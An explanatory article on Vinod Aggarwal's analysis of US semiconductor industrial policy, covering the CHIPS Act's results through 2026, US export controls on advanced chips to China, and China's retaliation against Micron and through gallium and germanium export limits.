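# Vinod Aggarwal on US chip subsidies and export controls against China

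## Aggarwal's account of why governments intervene in the chip industry

Vinod K. Aggarwal is a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how governments use trade, investment and subsidies against rival states. He directs the Berkeley Asia Pacific Economic Cooperation Study Center, edits the journal *Business and Politics*, and with Tai Ming Cheung edited *The Oxford Handbook of Geoeconomics and Economic Statecraft* (2025). Since about 2020 he has written, mostly with his Berkeley colleague Andrew Reddie, about the contest between the United States and China over advanced technology, in which semiconductors are central. The US government subsidises domestic chip factories under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 (the CHIPS Act). It also uses export controls, which forbid certain sales abroad or require a government licence for them, to restrict what companies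 may sell to China.

### Who makes chips, and who can stop them

A chip is a piece of silicon carrying electronic circuits, and every digital device needs at least one. In *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy*, Bown and Wang (2024) describe an industry split into stages, with different companies in each. Nvidia, Qualcomm and Apple design chips but own no chip factories. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips that other companies have designed. Intel and Samsung do both. Two American companies, Cadence and Synopsys, and a German one, Siemens EDA, dominate the design software. Five companies dominate the supply of factory machines: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA-Tencor in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands.

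ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which manufacturers need to print the finest circuit patterns on the most advanced chips. A government with legal power over a supplier like that can delay a factory on another continent by forbidding one sale. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call this kind of leverage "weaponized interdependence", and Aggarwal and Reddie (2025) adopt the term in *New economic statecraft and global technology conflicts*. China was badly placed in a conflict over this kind of leverage. Bown and Wang judged in 2024 that Chinese firms led in no stage of the supply chain, though they were competitive in packaging finished chips and made older types in large volumes.

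### From sanctions to "new economic statecraft"

Scholars of economic statecraft used to write mainly about sanctions and foreign aid. In *New Economic Statecraft*, Aggarwal and Reddie (2020) argued that the practice now extended beyond sanctions, and that analysts focused on arms control and the South China Sea were missing the economic side of great-power competition. In *Economic Statecraft in the 21st Century*, Aggarwal and Reddie (2021) gave three examples: industrial policy (government action to build up chosen industries), trade restrictions, and new rules that governments used to block foreign investment on national security grounds. In August 2023, in *Putting Biden’s “New Economic Statecraft” in Context*, Aggarwal and Reddie (2023) applied the term "new economic statecraft" to President Biden's order restricting American investment in Chinese chips, artificial intelligence and quantum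 computing.

Aggarwal's definition of new economic statecraft has widened. In *Searching for global equilibrium*, Aggarwal and Reddie (2024) defined it as intervention in trade and investment "for foreign policy reasons". The fullest version, from May 2025, covers government measures that "deliberately reshape market outcomes for strategic ends". Those ends include national wealth as well as security and influence abroad. The definition excludes ordinary regulation for efficiency or consumer protection, and it includes a domestic subsidy only if the government gives it with an explicit strategic intent. This condition is sensible but hard to check, because nearly every industry that wants help can give a strategic reason for it.

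"In a democracy, it is very easy for firms to lobby for protectionism," Aggarwal told Kim (2026) in *Dr. Aggarwal on the Rise of New Economic Statecraft*. He tells his business students that the best ways to get protection are to scream "national security" or "jobs", and failing that, both. He and his collaborators have been looking for a way to define in advance which industries matter for security. Without such a definition, he expects governments to end up protecting declining industries at the expense of rising ones.

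### At, behind and beyond the border

Aggarwal and Reddie sort interventions by where they take effect.

At-the-border measures control the movement of goods, capital or technology into or out of a country. Tariffs are the familiar example, and the screening of foreign investment is a newer one. US controls on exports of advanced chips are another. A company in California that wants to sell a restricted chip to a buyer in Shanghai must first get a licence, which the government can refuse.

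Behind-the-border measures are domestic policies that strengthen a country's own producers, such as subsidies, tax credits, public procurement and research funding. The CHIPS Act subsidies are the obvious example for chips. When the US government helps pay for a factory in Arizona, trade rules at the border stay the same, but the factory adds to world capacity, and a surplus can push down prices for producers elsewhere.

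Beyond-the-border measures shape what happens outside a country's territory, either through agreements with other states or through domestic law applied abroad. For chips, Aggarwal and Reddie give the example of the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes a chip for a Chinese customer. The chip never enters the United States, so an ordinary export control would not cover it. But the US government can require a licence for the sale because the factory used American machines and the customer probably used American design software.

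Aggarwal and Reddie classify the foreign direct product rule as a beyond-the-border measure because it governs the conduct of foreign firms on foreign soil. This is debatable, since they also say that a policy should be classified by its primary mechanism, and the rule's primary mechanism is to block a flow of goods, which is how they describe at-the-border measures. They concede that the categories overlap in practice (a subsidy that makes imports less attractive acts much like a tariff), and they defend the scheme as a way to ask why a government picks one tool over another. Their classification does show that the rule has force only as long as foreign factories need American tools, which the general label "export control" hides.

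Governments can also combine the three. Aggarwal and Reddie describe a country that imposes export controls for immediate protection, invests in its own industry for the long term, and forms a coalition to set international standards.

### Five factors, applied to advanced chips

To explain policies rather than only sort them, Aggarwal and Reddie offer a model with five factors: the market, domestic politics, the technology, international regimes, and the balance of power between states. They don't weight the factors or combine them in an equation, but they describe when they expect intervention to become more likely. Advanced chip manufacturing is a good industry for testing those expectations because the figures exist.

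Aggarwal and Reddie look at three features of the market: barriers to entry, the number of competitors, and the security of supply. They expect little strategic intervention where entry is easy, competitors are many, and supply is secure, but consider it likely if any one of these conditions is missing.

Advanced chips score badly on all of them. A leading-edge factory costs about $20 billion, according to Bown and Wang. Experience is also a barrier. Bown and Wang cite a study of memory chips from 1974 to 1992 in which the cost of each chip fell by 20 per cent every time a producer's cumulative output doubled. If none of that learning spread to competitors, a firm that had made eight times as many chips as a newcomer (three doublings) would have about half the newcomer's unit costs (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

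Bown and Wang report a 2021 estimate that TSMC accounted for 92 per cent and Samsung for 8 per cent of world production of chips below ten nanometres, then the most advanced class. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared market shares. A market split equally among ten firms would score 1,000, and a monopoly would score 10,000. On these shares, advanced chip production scored 92² + 8², or 8,528.

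American officials worry most about supply. The US share of world chip manufacturing capacity fell from 37 per cent in 1990 to 12 per cent in 2020, and the two companies that made the advanced chips were based in Taiwan and South Korea, where they were exposed to earthquakes and to a possible war with China or North Korea. The shortage of 2021 idled car factories in the United States and Germany and turned a theoretical worry into a political one. But the shortage also had causes other than foreign dependence. Bown and Wang trace much of it to the pandemic and some of it to US tariffs and to Chinese hoarding that US export controls had set off. A winter storm in Texas also knocked out several plants at once.

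Domestic politics can lead governments facing the same market to act differently. Some can plan and carry out policy independently of business lobbies, and others cannot. Aggarwal and Reddie call these strong and weak states. Following the political scientists Ling Chen and Miles Evers, they add that firms go along with a policy when they profit from it and resist when they do not. American chip companies had a lot to lose in China. Bown and Wang calculate that China accounted for roughly 30 per cent of semiconductor sales at Intel, Broadcom and Nvidia, and for half or more at Texas Instruments and Qualcomm. A US government should therefore find subsidies easier to pass than export controls, because companies are likely to unite behind subsidies that benefit them and against controls that hurt them.

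Aggarwal and Reddie regard dual use, a technology's capacity to serve both civilian and military purposes, as arguably the strongest technological trigger for intervention. The same advanced chip can train a commercial AI model or one for a weapons system, and a government that cannot tell which use a rival intends tends to assume the military one. They draw on the idea of a security externality, which they take from Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield. When a company sells to an adversary's economy, buyer and seller both gain, but the sale may also add to the adversary's military power, which harms the seller's whole country. Private firms have no reason to include that harm in their prices, so the state intervenes.

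Aggarwal and Reddie use a grid from Daniel Drezner that sorts technologies by whether they need large upfront investments and whether the public or private sector leads. Mobile apps are cheap to develop and private firms lead, so governments did little to create that industry. Private firms also lead in advanced chips, but the chips are enormously expensive. In Aggarwal and Reddie's reading, states have nearly always been involved in strategic industries of that kind, often quietly, through infrastructure, education and subsidies. But when innovations spread benefits widely across borders, a government may gain more by staying open than by restricting them.

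Aggarwal and Reddie use "international regimes" to mean the principles, rules and procedures that states have agreed on in a given field. The stronger the rules, the harder it is for a government to act alone. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules don't specifically ban export restrictions like those on chips, especially where a government cites national security. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the multilateral agreement on dual-use exports, sets broad lists and leaves enforcement to its members. The United States and its allies therefore faced few formal obstacles to new chip controls, though they still had to negotiate them with one another. Subsidies are more constrained because a WTO agreement limits export subsidies and allows retaliation against subsidies that harm other countries, so governments take care to present their chip programmes as domestic capacity building.

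It is unclear how much of this constraint survives. Aggarwal and Reddie call regimes a "vital piece of the puzzle", but Aggarwal has been blunter on his own. The title of his interview with Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), *The current rules-based order at the global level is dead*, is his own verdict. He dated the trouble to 2011, when the Obama administration began blocking WTO appellate judges. If he is right, the model implies more open subsidies as well as more controls.

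**The balance of power.** During the Cold War, the Western allies traded freely with each other and restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. After 1991, the United States led in most advanced technologies and saw little danger in openness. Aggarwal and Reddie think China's rise has brought back something like the Cold War situation, though so far the two powers are fighting mainly with trade restrictions and technology alliances. They draw on Andrew Kennedy and Darren Lim, who argue that a dominant state intervenes aggressively once a rising state's technical progress threatens the dominant state's military edge. Rivalry also magnifies the other factors, because officials view markets in terms of security and judge a technology by its use in war.

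Military rivalry may explain why the US government denies a country technology better than it explains why the government intervenes in the chip industry at all. In 1986 the United States pressed Japan, an ally that depended on it for military protection, into a semiconductor agreement under which Japan limited its exports and American firms were to supply 20 per cent of the Japanese market by 1992. From 1988 the US Defense Department also put $100 million a year into a research consortium of American chipmakers. The US government therefore intervened heavily when its competitor was not a military rival, but it did not try to stop Japan from making advanced chips.

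Together, the five factors predict that several governments will intervene heavily in advanced chips, using all three types of measure, and they have done so. This is weaker support for the model than it seems, because Aggarwal and Reddie already knew about chip policy when they developed the model and use chip policy to illustrate it throughout. The model would also predict intervention in a great many industries if vulnerability on one market dimension is enough to make intervention likely. And since all five factors favor intervention in advanced chips, this case cannot show which of them caused it.

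### Explaining intervention and judging it

The five-factor model explains when and how states intervene. It does not predict whether an intervention will succeed, how many chips a subsidy will yield, or by how many years an export control will delay a rival. A case in the same 2025 special issue shows that a government can intervene as the model would lead one to expect and still do it badly. In 2019 Japan restricted exports to South Korea of three materials that chipmakers need. With its supply chain exposed, the South Korean government responded with a programme to produce materials, parts and equipment at home. Min Gyo Koo, whose study Aggarwal and Reddie summarise, found that the programme lacked rigorous economic planning, misallocated resources and kept "zombie" firms alive.

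Aggarwal's newest book, *Governing Growth* (Di Tommaso and Aggarwal 2026), covers American industrial policy from Alexander Hamilton to Donald Trump. It was still in press in April 2026, but a bookseller lists the hardback for June and the paperback for 18 August, so both should now be out. According to the publisher's description, Di Tommaso and Aggarwal find that protectionist policy persisted behind free-trade rhetoric even after the turn to freer markets in the 1980s, and they compare the Obama, Biden and Trump presidencies. The book also gives context for the "likely consequences" of Trump's approach, according to the description, which mentions semiconductors once, alongside green industries, as a target of Biden's industrial policy.

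## The CHIPS Act: his judgment in 2023 and the results by 2026

President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022. Sargent, Sutter and Singh (2023), in *Frequently Asked Questions*, put the act's chip funding at $52.7 billion. Of this, $39 billion is for grants and loans to companies that build or expand chip plants in the United States, and $11 billion is for research and development. Smaller funds cover defence, training and cooperation with allies. Companies could also claim a tax credit worth 25 per cent of their capital spending on chip production. McKinsey's *The CHIPS and Science Act* (2022) put the credit's total value at about $24 billion.

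In their August 2023 essay, Aggarwal and Reddie give the Act's funding as $280 billion. That figure covers the whole Act, including general science programmes, and is more than five times the amount for chips.

They also misdescribe the Act's limits on business in China, writing that companies that do business there cannot produce chips smaller than 28 nanometres for ten years. The limits apply only to companies that take CHIPS money, and they restrict expansion. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Final National Security Guardrails for CHIPS for America*, for ten years after its award a recipient may not raise the capacity of an advanced plant in China by more than 5 per cent, or add production lines that raise an older-generation plant's capacity by more than 10 per cent. It may keep running its existing plants and upgrading their equipment.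 NIST's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), the text of the rule, also allows new plants that make older chips mainly for the Chinese market.

The rule does use 28 nanometres as the line between older and advanced logic chips (the kind that process data). Memory chips have separate limits, as Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Commerce Finalizes National Security Guardrails for CHIPS Incentives Program* (2023) explains. A company that breaks the terms can lose its whole award. The terms are still much milder than those in the essay, which probably helps explain why companies with large Chinese businesses accepted them.

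### The argument of the essay

Before raising their objections, Aggarwal and Reddie concede that making supply chains harder to disrupt is "a worthwhile goal", even at some loss of efficiency. In their view, markets put production where it is cheapest, but some goods, perhaps including chips, are too important for a government to leave to foreign suppliers.

When the government helps industries for security reasons, every industry has a motive to call itself strategic. In the 1950s, American textile companies claimed that woollen blankets were essential protection against nuclear radiation, and that the military needed lace for epaulets. Aggarwal made the same point to Kim in April 2026, with employment as a second excuse, when he joked about screaming "national security" or "jobs".

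Bringing production home is also expensive, and the extra cost passes along the supply chain to consumers. Even when support works, governments find it hard to stop. Aggarwal and Reddie ask how much support is enough and when the government should withdraw it, and write that the industry's answers are "as much support as possible" and "never". They also expect rivals to retaliate and allies to follow their own interests.

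Aggarwal and Reddie call it naive to think that all industrial policy will fail, and they want the government to decide in advance where its intervention should begin and end. They give no figure for the cost of reshoring, so later evidence can't show that they overestimated or underestimated it. Their claims about lobbying and exit are easier to check.

### Sematech

Their main historical evidence is Sematech, a research consortium, and the 1986 agreement with Japan. The agreement was partly meant to stop Japanese companies from dumping chips (selling them at unfairly low prices) in the United States. Fourteen American companies set up Sematech in 1987 to pool research on manufacturing methods, and the government paid half of its planned budget through the Defense Department.

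Aggarwal and Reddie list analysts' criticisms of it: disputes over how competitors should cooperate, a $1 million entry fee that kept out smaller firms, little serious innovation, and a fall in private investment. In their view, the most telling point is that Japanese firms had joined by 1996.

This is weak support for the claim that reshoring is expensive. Sematech was a research body that moved no commercial production back to the United States, so its troubles are a poor basis for estimating the cost of making chips in Arizona instead of Taiwan.

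The complaint about the fee is fair. Members paid 1 per cent of their chip revenue, with a minimum of $1 million, according to *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003). The minimum raised the rate for companies with less than $100 million in chip revenue, so one with $20 million would have paid 5 per cent.

The evidence on investment is less clear. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, compared members' research spending with that of other American chip firms. They reasoned that Sematech should raise members' spending if it committed them to research that also benefits competitors, which firms tend to neglect on their own, and lower it if it let them share research that each would otherwise have duplicated. They estimated that membership cut research spending by 1 to 1.5 per cent of sales, and concluded that Sematech mainly reduced duplication. Firms already have a strong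 private incentive to avoid duplication, they argued, so it doesn't justify a subsidy.

The estimate is fragile. When Flamm and Wang reran the original data, the effect almost vanished if they weighted every firm equally, and it reached 1.5 per cent only if they gave larger firms more weight. They also found that many firms in the sample did not make chips at all. When they kept only the dozen or so broad-line chipmakers, which included every Sematech member in the sample, the effect was no longer statistically significant. When they added specialised manufacturers, it became significant again, but only with larger firms given more weight.

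Lower spending might not be a loss. Suppose fourteen companies each spend $1 million on the same experiment. If they run it once and share the result, total spending falls by $13 million and everyone knows as much as before. So the lower spending that Aggarwal and Reddie count as a failure could mean the consortium was working as intended. Flamm and Wang also cite a study by John Horrigan of how share prices responded to Sematech's technical announcements, which found some evidence that even non-members gained. That may have been a case for the subsidy, because companies don't willingly pay for benefits that go to their competitors.

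Sematech is a counterexample on ending subsidies. Its federal funding ended by mutual agreement in 1996, and Flamm and Wang report that members' contributions then rose above their earlier level. They also say the consortium decided in 1995 to work with foreign companies, seven years after it had turned away the Japanese company NEC. The members were about to fund the consortium entirely themselves, so they may have had less reason to keep foreign companies out.

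### "Uniquely ill suited"

Aggarwal and Reddie call the United States "arguably uniquely ill suited" to economic statecraft, comparing it with strong states such as China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They argue that companies lobby Washington too successfully, too many agencies share authority, and no department matches Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. American technology companies are also reluctant to follow the government's lead because they need China as a supplier and a customer.

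For the CHIPS Act, the point about divided authority has not held up well. Congress gave the manufacturing money to one department, Commerce, which ran the awards through a single office. *Semiconductors* (2026), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office, found that Commerce had chosen its most recent projects by its published criteria and had given most weight to economic and national security. Companies were not reluctant either, as Intel, Samsung and TSMC all took the money and accepted the limits on China.

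But the office was slow to make awards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), Commerce invited applications in February 2023 and announced its first final award in September 2024, more than two years after the Act became law. It announced final awards to the other 18 of the first 19 companies between 15 November 2024 and 17 January 2025, after Donald Trump won the presidential election and before he took office.

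In March 2025 Trump told Congress to get rid of the Act. Congress kept it, but his administration renegotiated the terms, and by April 2026 Commerce had amended its agreements with 14 companies. It also cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of the research programme's $11 billion. Most of that was for Natcast, a nonprofit that was to run a national semiconductor research centre. After consulting the Justice Department, Commerce decided that Natcast's creation had broken federal law. GAO puts the loss at $64.1 million in costs and at least two years of planning.

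The programme's worst setback followed a change of president, which the essay doesn't list among American weaknesses. Neither lobbying nor quarrels between agencies explains the setback. Japan and South Korea, as democracies, can have the same problem, but China doesn't.

The word "uniquely" is also hard to defend. South Korea is on the list of strong states, yet it ran the chip-materials programme that Min Gyo Koo criticised. The American programme has administrative failings too. According to MeriTalk's *Watchdog Urges Stronger Fraud Controls for CHIPS Program*, GAO found that Commerce had no documented procedures for monitoring its fraud controls and had not considered audits to recover overpayments.

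The worry about lobbying looks better founded given which industries now get chip money. Commerce funded nine new projects between August 2025 and July 2026, and seven of them produce metals or magnets. USA Rare Earth has five, with $277 million in direct funding and a $1.3 billion loan for a mine, processing and magnet plants. Commerce counts these as part of the chip supply chain, and China's hold on rare earths gives them a real security case. Still, Aggarwal and Reddie expected more industries to be called "strategic" in this way.

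### What the money had bought

By July 2026, Commerce had awarded 24 companies about $31.7 billion in direct funding for 49 projects. It had paid out $13.1 billion by April, or 42 per cent of the awards made by then. But $7.9 billion of that went to Intel under a special arrangement. On GAO's figures, the other companies had received about $5.2 billion, or 22 per cent of what Commerce had awarded them.

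Some of this gap is deliberate, because Commerce normally pays only when a company reaches an agreed milestone, such as finishing a building or installing machines. Excluding Intel, companies had completed 24 milestones, about half by the expected date and all by the contractual deadline. Another 125 were in progress, nine of them behind schedule.

The schedules had often slipped before the contracts existed. The Congressional Research Service records these changes in planned opening or production dates:

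| Plant | First date | Later date | Reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona, first plant | 2024 | 2025 | Too few skilled installers |
| TSMC, Arizona, second plant | 2026 | 2028, then 2027 | Uncertain funding, then AI demand |
| Samsung, Texas | 2024 | 2025 | Slow federal funding |
| Micron, New York | 2028 | 2030 | Labour and supply shortages |
| Intel, Ohio | 2026 | 2030 | Business needs and market demand |

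Derek Scissors, a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, judges the Act by a different measure, private investment. In *Does the CHIPS and Science Act Argue for Industrial Policy?*, Scissors (2025) calls it "unambiguously successful in boosting private investment". Private spending on building computer and electronics plants rose tenfold between 2021 and 2024, to $127 billion. It had been just over $8 billion in the last year before the pandemic. In 2022 the United States had no plant that could make the most advanced chips. By August 2025, TSMC's Arizona plant had a yield (the share of chips that work) comparable to that of its plants in Taiwan.

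Scissors is wary of industrial policy. He expects waste and corruption, wants governments to state at the start whether a programme will end, and warns that success in chips may not carry over to industries such as shipbuilding. He shares much of Aggarwal's pessimism about how governments behave, but still thinks the gain in security was worth the cost.

His figures compare construction before and after the Act, so they cannot show how much companies would have built without subsidies. Samsung announced its Texas plant in November 2021, nine months before the Act became law, but companies may already have been counting on the money. A 2026 working paper cited by the Congressional Research Service found that chip companies began hiring in anticipation of subsidies as early as June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier bill.

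The boom in artificial intelligence also makes the Act's effect harder to judge. Todd Fisher, a former leader of the CHIPS office, told Schneider (2026), in *How the US Won Back Chip Manufacturing*, that the building boom was "definitely not baked in", since the Act passed before ChatGPT existed. Fisher is defending his own work, but the chronology supports him on the plants that companies planned in 2021 and 2022. It supports him less on later plants. When TSMC brought its second plant forward, an executive credited AI demand. The subsidies probably helped start the building boom, and AI has since enlarged it by an amount that can't be determined from construction totals.

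The Heritage Foundation's *Why the CHIPS Act Fell Short of Its Strategic Promise* also cautions that companies can still buy back their own shares with other money, though they may not use CHIPS money for it. If a company would have built the plant anyway, the grant frees its own cash for shareholders.

Investment was still growing in late 2026. TSMC plans to spend $165 billion in the United States, according to Cytera's *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence* (2026). The White House's *President Trump Delivers Historic Investment in American Technological Dominance* (2026) reports that Trump broke ground on the Arizona expansion in December. The newest CHIPS money is going to other projects. Cytera welcomes $874 million in proposed awards for AI memory, optical links and other parts of AI computing, arguing that the United States should control a few bottlenecks and leave the rest to allies.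 In October, Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards to 4 firms* (2026) reported further awards for research on power chips.

### The shortage of skilled workers

Aggarwal told Kim that Samsung and TSMC were investing in Texas and Arizona, but that both companies said they could not find workers with the necessary skills. He wants federal and state governments to do much more training, and points to European policies that support people while they move between jobs.

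TSMC's record supports his judgment, at least for construction. In July 2023 the company blamed the delay to its first plant on a lack of workers who could install chipmaking equipment. Local building unions objected to its plan to bring some from Taiwan, and that December the two sides reached an agreement that reportedly covered both training and foreign specialists. The plant's later yield suggests that TSMC found or trained people to run it. The evidence from Samsung is weaker, since press reports linked its delay to slow federal funding.

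The Semiconductor Industry Association projected that 67,000 new chip jobs, 58 per cent of those created between 2023 and 2030, would go unfilled. The association lobbies for the industry, so Aggarwal's warning about companies that plead for help applies to its forecast. But the government has spent very little on training workers. About 1 per cent of the first $30.7 billion in awards, or $293 million, was for training, and companies had received only $11.2 million of that by April 2026, according to GAO. The cancellation of Natcast also ended plans for a national centre to train chip workers.

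### Intel and the problem of exit

Intel won the largest grant, $7.9 billion for six projects. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to release the $5.7 billion it had not yet paid, along with $3.2 billion from a defence programme, in return for 9.9 per cent of the company. It also dropped the remaining milestones and agreed to count Intel's projects as complete once the company had spent the amount of the grant on eligible costs, which it already had. Commerce therefore regards all six as finished, although Intel was still building its Ohio plant in June 2026 and had warned a year earlier that it might cancel the project if it could not find more customers.

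Aggarwal and Reddie predicted that companies would never want support to end. With Intel, the government made its own exit harder by taking a shareholding, which has no end date, whereas a grant tied to milestones ends with the last one. The government also gave up its power to withhold money if Intel failed to build. If Intel's share of its own manufacturing business falls below 51 per cent, the government may buy another 5 per cent of the company at $20 a share, a term that Intel's finance chief described as a deterrent to selling the business. In the deal's favour, a later administration could recover some or all of the money by selling the shares, which it could not do with an ordinary grant.

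Intel is no longer an exception in giving the government a stake. GlobalFoundries said in August 2025 that the government had taken no stake in it. Fourteen months later, Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries to operate two Japan-funded fabs in New York* (2026) reported that the government would take about 4 per cent, and that Japan would finance two new plants with up to $21 billion. USA Rare Earth gave the government shares worth as much as its grant.

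Not every company has received "as much support as possible". Micron obtained an extra $275 million in 2025. But when GlobalFoundries renegotiated its award in October 2026, the Commerce Department moved up to $955 million between projects and left the total unchanged, according to Semiconductor Today's *GlobalFoundries’ CHIPS Program award amended to support $5bn investment*.

The tax credit may be a better test of exit than Intel, because it is open to any company that builds and Congress gave it an end date. Plants qualify only if construction begins before 31 December 2026. Yet in 2025, with the building boom well under way, Congress raised the rate from 25 to 35 per cent. The original cost estimate of $24 billion implied about $96 billion of qualifying investment at the old rate. TSMC alone plans to invest $165 billion. Not all of that will qualify, but the credit will probably cost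 far more than Congress expected in 2022.

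## Export controls, allies and China's retaliation, 2022 to 2024

On 7 October 2022, two months after President Biden signed the CHIPS Act, the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking technology to all of China. Earlier controls had mostly targeted individual companies, such as the phone and telecoms maker Huawei.

### What the rules restricted

The rules first targeted the chips that companies use to train advanced AI models. To stop China from making such chips itself, they also covered design software, factory machines and the parts Chinese firms would need to build their own. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, puts the threshold for advanced processors at 14 to 16 nanometres.

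A chip factory also needs engineers to install, adjust and repair its machines, so the rules barred "US persons", meaning American companies, citizens and permanent residents, from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence. In *Clashes of techno-statecraft*, a 2024 article in the journal that Aggarwal edits, Moon and Yeon count tacit knowledge among the things the rules withheld.

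To reach foreign companies, Commerce used the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology. It applied the rule to advanced computing chips, to items for Chinese supercomputers, and to 28 Chinese organisations that had supported military computing.

An AI chip needed a licence only if it reached both a processing score of 4,800 and a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The score multiplies the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so Nvidia's A100, at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, scores 4,992. Nvidia cut the A100's data-exchange speed to 400 gigabytes per second, left its processing score unchanged, and sold the modified chip in China as the A800.

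In October 2023 Commerce dropped the link-speed test and extended the rules to chips scoring as low as 1,600 if they packed enough performance into their area. If a designer splits a large chip in two, each half has half the score but the same score per square millimetre, so splitting became a much less useful way around the rules. The update also covered 43 more countries, and companies anywhere with a parent in China, to stop Chinese firms from buying through subsidiaries abroad.

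The update of 2 December 2024 extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data quickly to an AI processor. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* cites an estimate that this memory makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. Three companies dominate the market: SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. Because the Korean firms use American machines, Commerce could restrict their sales as well as Micron's. Commerce also added 140 organisations to its Entity List, which names buyers that need a licence, and claimed potential authority over any chipmaking machine containing even one chip made with American equipment. But Chinese companies had begun stockpiling the memory by early August, after press reports that controls were coming.

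### The Micron ban

In August 2023 Aggarwal and Reddie warned that policies of this kind would inevitably lead to a "race to the bottom", as countries retaliate against one another's protection. They also warned that allies would respond in their own ways, some less aligned with American priorities than Washington might hope. They used Micron, the largest US maker of memory chips, as an example of both.

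China's internet regulator announced a security review of Micron's products on 31 March 2023 (translated in DigiChina's *Targeting U.S. Chip Firm Micron, China’s Cybersecurity Reviews Continue to Evolve*, 2023). On 21 May it told operators of "critical information infrastructure" to stop buying Micron's products. The US Commerce Department replied that the regulator's claims had "no basis in fact", according to Axios' *Chinese agency claims U.S. chipmaker Micron poses national security risk* (2023). The ban's scope was vague, and Emily Weinstein, a Georgetown University researcher, said that technically anything could qualify (quoted in Weerasekara and Lin, 2023). The ban was more likely retaliation for the October 2022 rules than the security measure Beijing said it was.

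The ban on Micron was easier for China because Chinese buyers could switch to South Korea's SK hynix and Samsung, which sell the same kinds of memory. Aggarwal and Reddie argue that Beijing knew this and that it "simplified its decision". They note that the United States had asked for the gap to be left unfilled. Their argument is plausible, but they infer it from the state of the market and cite no evidence of how Beijing decided.

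Micron soon raised its forecast of its losses. The day after the ban, its finance chief forecast a loss of a low to high single-digit percentage of revenue, according to Butts in *Micron gauges damage after China’s sales ban*. By 16 June, Micron reported in its *Form 8-K* (2023) that half of its sales to companies based in mainland China and Hong Kong, including sales through distributors, were at risk. The sales at risk made up a low-double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue.

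The table shows Micron's sales in mainland China. The dollar figures come from YCharts' *Micron Technology Inc (MU)* and the shares after 2022 from Bullfincher's *Revenue breakdown by Products & Services*, both compilations of company data. The approximate 2022 share comes from Reuters' *China fails Micron's products in security review, bars some purchases*.

| Fiscal year, ending around 31 August | Revenue from mainland China | Share of Micron's total |
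|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $3.3 billion | about 10% |
| 2023 | $2.2 billion | 14% |
| 2024 | $3.0 billion | 12% |
| 2025 | $2.6 billion | 7% |

The fall in 2023 is poor evidence of the ban's effect, because memory sales slumped everywhere and the ban applied only to the last three months of that fiscal year. The later years are more useful. Between 2023 and 2025 Micron's total revenue more than doubled, while its revenue from mainland China grew by 21 per cent. If China had kept its earlier share of about 10 per cent of Micron's revenue, Micron would have sold about $3.7 billion there in 2025, or $1.1 billion more than it did. That shortfall is about 3 per cent of Micron's total revenue, closer to the first forecast than the second.

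This rough estimate could be too high or too low. AI orders from American customers would have pushed China's share down even without a ban. But China was also building data centres quickly, and Micron might have sold them more than its old share.

Micron's server chip business in China never recovered from the ban. In October 2025, Jin and Goh reported in *Micron to exit server chips business in China after ban, sources say* that Micron would stop supplying data centres in China, but would still sell to car and phone makers and to two Chinese customers with large data centres abroad. Micron confirmed in its *Statement on Data Center Business in China* (2025) that the ban had affected this business. It told investors in its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2025), that the ban had hurt its ability to compete "in China and elsewhere".

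In the first half of 2024, Samsung's revenue in China rose by 82 per cent and SK hynix's by 122 per cent, according to Che (2024), in *China spends big on Samsung, SK Hynix chips in first half*. TechNode's *Samsung and SK Hynix saw strong growth in China in 2024* (2025) reports that Samsung's revenue there rose by 54 per cent for the whole year. Both Samsung figures include phones and other electronics.

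Most of this growth probably had nothing to do with the ban. Memory revenue grew by 72 per cent worldwide in 2024, according to Gartner (2025), and Micron's revenue grew by 73 per cent, faster than Samsung's chip revenue. Chinese buyers were also stockpiling because they expected more US controls.

Jin and Goh name Samsung and SK hynix as beneficiaries of the ban in the server market, along with two Chinese memory makers, YMTC and CXMT. So Aggarwal and Reddie were probably right that the Korean firms would gain, but these totals don't show whether those firms gained the "significant market share" that Aggarwal and Reddie expected. Their essay also doesn't mention that Chinese firms might take some of Micron's business.

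### Gallium, germanium and the race of retaliation

The essay also leaves out a stronger form of retaliation that had begun three weeks earlier. On 3 July 2023 China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need a government licence from 1 August. Manufacturers use gallium in radar, power electronics and LEDs, and germanium in fibre optics and night-vision equipment. China produced about 98 per cent of the world's primary gallium and about 60 per cent of its refined germanium. No American ally could quickly replace that supply, so the metals gave China the kind of leverage that chipmaking machines give the United States and its allies.

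On 3 December 2024, the day after the second US update, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The order also forbade companies in other countries to pass Chinese supplies on to American buyers. China thereby claimed authority over sales between foreigners, as the United States does under the foreign direct product rule. The ban had little immediate effect on direct trade, because China had shipped no gallium or germanium to the United States in the first ten months of 2024, according to Chinese customs data.

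A week after the US update, China opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia. Its regulators had already used merger reviews in this way, most notably by delaying Intel's purchase of the Israeli chipmaker Tower until the deal collapsed. Foreign officials told CSIS that Chinese diplomats had privately admitted such cases were retaliation for export controls.

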